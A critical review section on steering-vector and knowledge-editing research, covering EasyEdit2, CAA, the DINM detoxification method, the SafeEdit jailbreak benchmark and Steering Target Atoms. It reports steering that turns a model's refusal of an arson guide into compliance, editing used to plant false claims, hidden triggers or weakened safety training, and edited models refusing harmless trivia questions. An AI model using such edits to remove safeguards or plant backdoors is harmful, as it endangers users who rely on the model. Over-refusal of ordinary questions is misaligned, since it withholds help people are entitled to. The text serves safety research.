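Contrastive activation addition (CAA), one of the toolkit's main methods, finds such a direction by comparing answers that show the wanted behavior with answers that do not. For $n$ questions $q_i$, each with a wanted answer $a_i^{+}$ and an unwanted answer $a_i^{-}$, the vector is the average difference in activations:

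$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[h(q_i, a_i^{+}) - h(q_i, a_i^{-})\right].$$

ZJUNLP's *The EasyEdit2 Project*, the toolkit's web page, gives an example with one pair of answers to the question "How do you feel now?" The wanted answer is "As an AI, I am filled with joy!" and the unwanted one is "As an AI, I don't have feelings." The vector generator runs the model on the question with each answer and subtracts one set of activations from the other. This cancels much of what the two versions share, such as the question. The result reflects the difference between joy and having no feelings, but also accidental differences in wording, which more pairs would average out.

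A second module, the vector applier, then wraps the model so that the model adds $v$ whenever it runs. In the example, the wrapped model answers new questions, such as "What are your hobbies?", and a final call to `reset_all()` removes the vector.

The web page's claim that this happens "without affecting other responses" is doubtful. The formula does not depend on the topic, so a vector that stays switched on also acts on questions unrelated to feelings. The main experiments do not include a locality test that could settle the matter.

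The toolkit also supports steering by prompt and LM-Steer, which learns a linear change to the model's output embeddings. Users can save vectors in a library and merge several into one.

Xu and colleagues list six kinds of behavior that EasyEdit2 can steer, with an example of each:

- Safety: the model refuses to give a guide to arson, and after steering it begins to provide one.
- Sentiment: it expresses joy instead of denying that it has feelings.
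- Personality: it claims to be conscious.
- Reasoning pattern: it skips a long deliberation about whether 9.11 or 9.8 is bigger.
- Factuality: it names Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden as president.
- Language: it answers a question about Lionel Messi in Chinese.

The reasoning example is less successful than the paper suggests. The unsteered model correctly concludes that 9.8 is bigger, while the steered one briefly answers that the numbers are equal. The safety example steers the model toward complying with harmful requests, a direction the researchers chose because most current models already refuse them. They warn that the same tool can remove safe behavior as well as add it.

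They measured two of the six behaviors, safety and sentiment, on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. For safety, the models continued 1,200 prompts, and a classifier scored each continuation for toxicity. The table shows the percentage of non-toxic continuations for safety and of positive outputs for sentiment.

| Method | Gemma, non-toxic | Gemma, positive | Qwen, non-toxic | Qwen, positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
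| No steering | 58.29 | 59.38 | 58.38 | 55.54 |
| CAA | 64.72 | 72.76 | 66.88 | 66.32 |
| LM-Steer | 63.80 | 60.38 | 73.47 | 59.38 |
| Automatic prompt | 58.96 | 66.96 | 60.13 | 62.16 |

Every method improved on the unsteered model, and Steering Target Atoms, a refinement of CAA, scored about the same as CAA on Gemma. But the safety gains were modest. CAA reduced the share of Gemma's continuations that were toxic from 42% to 35%. LM-Steer reduced Qwen's toxicity the most, but in the sentiment test it lowered that model's fluency score from 5.03 to 3.32.

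Xu and colleagues advertise control from a single example, but their experiments used 2,000 training examples for each behavior. The comparison with prompting may also be unfair, because the models appear to be the versions without instruction training, which are not built to follow prompts. Xu and colleagues note that prompting often does well with little setup. They also found that a larger $\alpha$ does not reliably improve the result and can make the model unstable.

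### Steering compared with weight editing

Removing a steering vector restores the original model exactly. A weight edit is that easy to reverse only if someone has kept the old weights. Li and colleagues found that making a second edit in the opposite direction did not fully return the model to its earlier state.

Weight edits are more permanent than steering vectors, which can be an advantage. Anyone who copies the edited weights also gets the edit and needs no special software to use it. A steering vector works only while the person running the model applies it, so a developer who releases a model's weights cannot rely on one to keep the model safe. Only some methods in the first EasyEdit, such as ROME and MEND, permanently alter the model, though Xu and colleagues describe the toolkit itself that way. IKE and SERAC leave the original weights unchanged.

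Steering with CAA and editing with ROME both require direct access to the model, because CAA needs to reach its activations and ROME rewrites its weights. Methods that work through the prompt can also be used on models available only through a company's interface. EasyEdit's README as of May 2024, *An Easy-to-use Knowledge Editing Framework for Large Language Models*, includes another option for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The toolkit could use OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which returned the name of a new model but not its weights.

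Steering can also slow a model down. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), a different team at Zhejiang University, built a rival toolkit, EasySteer, on vLLM, a program for serving many requests at once. They steered all 28 layers of a 1.5-billion-parameter model and gave it one long problem at a time. The model produced 68 tokens per second on vLLM without steering, 57 with EasySteer and 34 with EasyEdit2. With many problems at once, EasySteer exceeded 7,000 tokens per second, while EasyEdit2 could not run the test because it did not support batches. The team was comparing its own toolkit with competitors, but the lack of batch support is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to serve a steered model to many users.

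### Upkeep and use

The group still maintains the toolkit. A mirrored copy of the EasyEdit README lists a major upgrade on July 8, 2026, which added support for version 5 of Transformers, the library EasyEdit uses to load models. It also added new models, made editing across several GPUs more reliable and expanded support for vLLM, so EasySteer's speed comparison may no longer apply. An open-source incentive program run by the China Computer Federation selected EasyEdit five days later, according to the same README.

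EasyEdit's list of methods is now much longer than the original paper's and includes DINM, from Mengru Wang's detoxification paper, and recent methods such as AlphaEdit and UltraEdit. KE, an early relative of MEND, appears in the original paper's overview of methods, but the README lists it as unsupported.

The clearest evidence that other researchers use EasyEdit is CLMEEval, a benchmark for editing models that write code. According to the EasyEdit log, CLMEEval's developers built it on the toolkit, and ICSE, a leading software engineering conference, accepted their paper for 2025. Outside researchers have also contributed to EasyEdit's implementations of their own methods. Tom Hartvigsen helped implement GRACE, and a team at East China Normal University supported the module for MELO.

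Package downloads are a poor guide to how many people use EasyEdit, because users who follow the README copy the code directly from the repository, and the download count excludes those copies. Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, recorded only 18 downloads of the `easyedit2` package in a month in early 2026, and no other packages that depend on it.

Because EasyEdit is widely used, its errors can also affect many people's results. The bugs in ROME and MEMIT that the group fixed in November 2024 could have affected the results of anyone who had used EasyEdit to test those methods. Some results also depend on the settings. To reproduce ROME's scores on KnowEdit, for example, users have to turn off half-precision arithmetic, a common way to save memory.

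## How Wang's safety research fits the editing program

Zhang and colleagues listed safer models among the uses of knowledge editing, but they also described a gap. The first version of their study, from January 2024, already calls editing methods for safety "predominantly confined to the token level", meaning that they mostly taught models to avoid toxic words. A model that cannot write "bomb" also cannot tell anyone not to build one. The study called for edits that work on the meaning of a whole response and hold up against adversarial inputs, which are requests worded to get around a model's safety training. Mengru Wang's detoxification paper takes up both points. (Detoxification here means making a model give safe answers to harmful requests.)

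The group's existing tools did not fit this task well. ROME needs a named subject to place its edit, but a harmful request may have none, and an attack can run over many sentences. Wang and colleagues therefore left ROME and MEMIT out of their comparison and developed a method that needs no subject.

### SafeEdit

They first built a benchmark, SafeEdit. GPT-4 wrote 540 harmful questions, 60 in each of nine categories: offensiveness, bias, physical harm, mental harm, illegal activities, ethics, privacy, pornography and politics. The researchers combined these questions with 48 attack templates they had collected or written. Each item also has a safe response from GPT-4 and an unsafe one, usually from an older OpenAI model. The test set has 1,350 items.

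The scores follow the group's measures for factual edits:

| Factual editing | SafeEdit | What SafeEdit tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Defense success | The attack used to make the edit |
| Generalization | Defense generalization | The question without the attack, a new attack, a new question, or both new |
| Locality | General performance | Trivia questions, summaries and fluency |

SafeEdit has no counterpart to portability, and generalization means something different there. A factual edit is usually considered damaging if it changes the answer to a different question, but in SafeEdit one edit is supposed to change the answers to every other harmful question too. This makes the task closer to safety training than to correcting a fact.

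The researchers trained a classifier on 1,800 human-labeled responses to decide whether each response is safe, and it was about 97% accurate. It does not check whether a response makes sense, which later turned out to matter a lot. The researchers set aside only three templates as unseen attacks, so the scores for new attacks may depend on those three.

### How DINM makes an edit

DINM (Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring) is named after the monitoring of a patient's nerves during surgery. It needs one attack $X$, a safe response $Y_{\text{safe}}$ and an unsafe response $Y_{\text{unsafe}}$.

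It first chooses a layer. The model processes both responses, and DINM compares the resulting activations $h_\ell$ at each layer $\ell$. It picks the layer where they are furthest apart:

$$\ell_{\text{toxic}} = \arg\max_{\ell}\; \lVert h_\ell^{\text{safe}} - h_\ell^{\text{unsafe}} \rVert_2.$$

On Mistral-7B-v0.1, the selected layer was the last of 32 for every test item. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it was layer 29 for 1,147 of the 1,350 items and layer 30 or 32 for the rest. Each layer adds its output to that of the earlier layers, so differences can accumulate. A raw distance may therefore favor late layers whether or not they contain anything specifically toxic.

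DINM then tunes one matrix in that layer, the MLP's $W_V$, and freezes all other weights. The first part of its loss is low when the model is likely to give the safe response:

$$\mathcal{L}_e = -\log P_{W^t}(Y_{\text{safe}} \mid [X; S]).$$

Here $W^t$ stands for the model's weights after $t$ steps, and $S$ is a short system prompt that DINM adds to the end of every request. It begins "If the user's request is reasonable, give the correct answer."

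The second part is a penalty for changing the model's response to an ordinary request $q$. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

$$\mathcal{L}_c = \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{W^t}(\cdot \mid [q;S]) \,\big\Vert\, P_{W}(\cdot \mid [q;S])\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = c\,\mathcal{L}_e + \mathcal{L}_c.$$

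The original weights are $W$, and $c$, set to 0.1, balances the two parts. DINM takes ten gradient steps on the total. This is fine-tuning of a single matrix, much like FT-M, apart from the choice of layer, the system prompt and the penalty.

### Results and costs

The researchers edited a fresh copy of the model for each test item. In the table, "unseen inputs" is the average of the four generalization tests, and the first two score columns show percentages of safe responses.

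| Model | Method | Edited attack | Unseen inputs | Trivia | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Unedited | 44.44 | 43.51 | 55.15 | 22.29 |
| | FT-L | 97.70 | 74.04 | 55.71 | 22.42 |
| | MEND | 92.88 | 62.47 | 55.27 | 22.39 |
| | DINM | 96.02 | 86.74 | 53.37 | 20.22 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Unedited | 41.33 | 47.30 | 51.24 | 16.43 |
| | FT-L | 69.85 | 57.38 | 56.34 | 16.80 |
| | MEND | 88.74 | 66.12 | 54.78 | 17.74 |
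| | DINM | 95.41 | 96.84 | 47.53 | 13.01 |

DINM did far better than the other methods on unseen inputs. An edit in one category also carried over to the others, with defense rates above 70% on Llama and 95% on Mistral.

In a separate test, Wang and colleagues compared DINM with direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard form of safety training that learns from many pairs of better and worse responses. DINM used one example and scored higher, 97.12% to 93.70% on Mistral. On Llama, DINM scored 92.20% in the main table but averaged 88.23% across the three runs in the appendix. Both figures are above DPO's 84.20%, though the weakest of the three runs only matched it.

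The edits that produced these gains also sometimes made models refuse harmless questions. When asked which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court, the edited models usually apologized and said they had no opinions. DINM also tended to make models repeat sentences.

Wang and colleagues call the loss of general ability "relatively minor", but their main table measures it for only one edit, which left Mistral's trivia score at 47.53. The two other edits, reported in the appendix, left the score at 44.56 and 36.56, so the main table shows the smallest of the three losses.

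### Does the edit remove anything toxic?

Wang and colleagues suggest that DINM partly erases "toxic regions" of a model, while DPO leaves them in place and only bypasses them. They tested DINM's components by removing them one at a time. The table shows the percentage of safe responses when both the question and the attack are new.

| Setup | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Mistral-7B-v0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 21.15 | 48.70 |
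| System prompt only | 55.33 | 74.81 |
| DINM without the system prompt | 52.17 | 60.60 |
| DINM with a randomly chosen layer | 60.07 | 62.07 |
| DINM without the penalty | 76.67 | 93.37 |
| Full DINM | 77.54 | 93.59 |

On this test, the system prompt alone worked better than the edit alone on both models. The two together worked much better than either, so the edit does contribute, but a large part of DINM's defense against new attacks comes from a sentence that someone has to add to every request. This weakens the case for DINM as a permanent change to the model.

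The choice of layer matters too. Editing Mistral's last layer, layer 32, as the method chose, gave an average of 96.55% across all five defense tests, compared with 77.57% for layer 31. The "random" layer, layer 1, had the worst average of the three alternatives tested. These results show that the last layer is a good place to edit Mistral, but not that toxicity is stored there. The last layer has the most direct influence on the next word, so it may simply be a good place to force a refusal.

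The penalty appears to do little. Without it, Llama's trivia score was slightly higher and Mistral's slightly lower.

The direct evidence for erasure comes from a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognize toxic internet comments from a model's activations. The researchers measured how closely the columns of $W_V$ aligned with the probe's direction. On Mistral, the only model they report this for, DINM reduced the measured toxicity by 2.72%. Such a small change seems unlikely to explain a defense rate of 97%. A probe for toxic comments may also miss what makes a model give illegal advice.

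They also found that DPO shifted the activations entering $W_V$, while DINM left them unchanged. DINM changes only $W_V$, so for the same input it cannot affect anything the model computes before that matrix. Wang and colleagues describe their account of the mechanism as hypothetical, and these results give little reason to treat it as more than that.

### Independent tests of DINM

Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Detoxification*, measured how closely an edited model's responses to harmless requests resembled the original model's. On a similarity scale where higher is better, DINM scored 66.16 on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, 13.55 on Llama-2-7B-Chat and 3.92 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Yet the Llama 3 model's trivia score fell only from 64.83 to 62.98. SafeEdit's own tests of general ability can therefore miss severe damage to ordinary conversation.

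Lu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, ToxEdit, and they probably copied their defense scores for DINM on Llama 2 from the original paper, since the numbers are identical. The similarity scores are new, however, and an experiment on ToxEdit supports them. ToxEdit keeps the original matrix and an edited copy, and a classifier sends only harmful-looking requests to the copy. Removing the classifier lowered similarity on Llama 3 from 95.36 to 6.71. Limiting when the edit applies, as SERAC does for facts, seems to protect ordinary responses much better than DINM's penalty.

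A more serious problem is that some of the "safe" responses were nonsense. Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, used DINM on six models and checked the responses for repetition as well as safety. Unsafe responses almost disappeared, but Llama-3-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-7B produced almost nothing but repeated text. A safety classifier passes a response like "Car. Car. Car." because it contains nothing harmful. Dong and colleagues call this "pseudo-detoxification". Only Qwen2-7B gave safe responses without noticeable repetition.

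The main comparison may make Mistral's results look worse than they should, because it used a learning rate fifty times the one Wang and colleagues had chosen for that model. Dong and colleagues also tried lower rates, including the original one. These lower rates caused less repetition but did not make the model much safer.

Their other tests were also discouraging. When they made ten edits in sequence, failures (unsafe or repetitive responses) fell steadily only on Llama-2-7B. Even Qwen2-7B got worse after more than eight edits. In nine languages, DINM worked consistently only on Qwen2-7B, and edits made in English usually carried over poorly to other languages. DINM still generally beat FT-M, the stronger form of fine-tuning missing from the original comparison. DINM may well be the better method, but neither looks ready to protect a deployed model.

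### Editing as a safety risk

The same techniques can make models less safe. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that knowledge editing attracts malicious users because it is easy to obtain, cheap, effective and hard to detect. They name EasyEdit as one of the libraries that let people with little programming experience edit a model. They also cite studies that used editing to insert false claims, social biases or hidden triggers, or to weaken a model's safety training. An attacker could upload the altered model to a public platform under a name similar to the original's, since these platforms do not verify what has changed.

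The argument relies partly on inflated scores from the usual tests. But an attacker may need to plant only one false claim, and most of ROME's single edits held up even in the *Mirage* study's stricter test. The inflated scores therefore weaken the claim that editing is reliable more than the claim that it is dangerous. Anyone with a model's weights could also do harm with ordinary fine-tuning, so editing adds risk mostly because it takes fewer resources and changes the model less.

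Editing can also reduce safety by accident. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) reports that, with most editing methods, even dozens of edits can compromise a model's safety. Someone who only wants to update facts would therefore need to retest the model's safety afterward.

### Steering Target Atoms

Wang's next major safety paper, *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), introduced Steering Target Atoms (STA), a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged. STA is meant to remove the accidental differences that an ordinary steering vector picks up from its examples.

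It does this with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation vector $h$ as a combination of many features, only a few of them active at a time. The paper calls these features "atoms":

$$h \approx \sum_j a_j d_j + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The number $a_j$ measures how active atom $j$ is, $d_j$ is its direction, and $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a fixed offset. For a set of questions with safe and unsafe answers, STA computes two differences for each atom. The first, $\Delta a_j$, is how much more active the atom is on average in the safe answers. The second, $\Delta f_j$, is how much more often it is active in them at all. STA keeps the atoms that pass a threshold on both measures and turns them back into a steering vector:

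$$v = \sum_{j:\; \Delta a_j \ge \tau_a,\; \Delta f_j \ge \tau_f} \Delta a_j\, d_j + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v.$$

The offset is an odd thing to include, because it would cancel out in a difference between two activation vectors.

The researchers tested STA on SafeEdit and on RealToxicPrompts, a set of text openings that can lead models to write toxic continuations. The table shows the average defense rate across the two and, in parentheses, the score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

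| Model | No steering | Better of two safety prompts | CAA | STA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 59.97 (67.55) | 63.24 (67.48) | 79.88 (68.54) | 83.45 (65.05) |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 83.89 (75.66) | 88.58 (74.83) | 95.12 (75.21) | 97.56 (71.65) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.08 (43.97) | 61.14 (41.55) | 70.74 (44.35) | 72.23 (39.35) |

STA gave the best defense on all three models, and even four examples were enough for a useful vector. It scored 1.5 to 3.6 points higher than CAA on defense but 3.5 to 5 points lower in mathematics, and about the same on MMLU, the general knowledge exam. These results do not support the paper's suggestion that selecting atoms reduces side effects.

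This paper also compares steering directly with prompts, which is relevant because DINM had relied heavily on its system prompt. The researchers turned a safety prompt into a vector by subtracting the model's activations without the prompt from those with it. On the instruction-tuned Gemma model, the vector defended against attacks better than the prompt it came from. With the vector, the model also paid more attention to the harmful part of a request, which may explain why attacks distracted it less. A better prompt might close the gap, though, since no one can test them all.

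Wang's other papers often deal with unwanted side effects. Two of the abstracts on the ACL Anthology page *Mengru Wang* are about unlearning. KnowUnDo (2024) found that methods for removing private or copyrighted material often erase too much, and ReLearn (2025) is designed to remove knowledge without making the model's writing less coherent. Her 2024 review of knowledge mechanisms discusses why knowledge stored in weights is fragile. AutoSteer (2025), a steering method for models that also process images, intervenes only when a probe detects a safety risk, much as ToxEdit does.

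### Stronger control makes models less useful

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, a paper Wang co-wrote, put weight changes and steering into one formula. If a linear layer turns an input $x$ into $Wx + b$, the controlled layer computes

$$(W + m_1\Delta W)\,x + (b + m_2\Delta b).$$

A weight edit changes $W$, and a steering vector changes only $b$. The numbers $m_1$ and $m_2$ set the strength of these changes. The effect of a weight edit, $m_1\Delta W x$, depends on the input $x$, while a steering vector adds the same $m_2\Delta b$ whatever the input.

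Xu and colleagues then measured what happens as the strength increases. For each request $q$ they used a matched pair of answers, such as a positive restaurant review $A_p$ and a negative one $A_n$. "Preference" is how strongly the model favors the first over the second. "Utility" is how likely it is to give either of them, as opposed to anything else:

$$\text{preference} = \log\frac{P(A_p \mid q)}{P(A_n \mid q)}, \qquad \text{utility} = \log\frac{P(A_p \mid q) + P(A_n \mid q)}{1 - P(A_p \mid q) - P(A_n \mid q)}.$$

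Suppose the two probabilities start at 0.03 and 0.01 and fall to 0.009 and 0.001 under stronger control. Preference rises from 1.1 to 2.2, because the positive review is now nine times as likely as the negative one. But utility falls from −3.2 to −4.6, because both reviews have become less likely.

The researchers found this pattern on Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with steering, fine-tuning of one matrix, and LoRA, which trains small added matrices. Preference at first rose roughly in line with the strength of the intervention, then leveled off. Utility was highest with almost no intervention and fell as the strength increased in either direction. They attribute this to strong control pushing activations outside the range produced in training, so that the model's later layers can no longer process them properly. They also propose a training method, SPLIT, to improve the trade-off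 between preference and utility.

Xu and colleagues' measure of utility is narrow, since a model that switched to a third, equally good review would also lose points. But Dong and colleagues found a similar tradeoff when they tested what models write. Stronger DINM edits produced fewer unsafe responses but more repetition. DINM tunes the same kind of matrix that Xu and colleagues fine-tuned, so their account may explain why it is hard to make DINM both safe and fluent.
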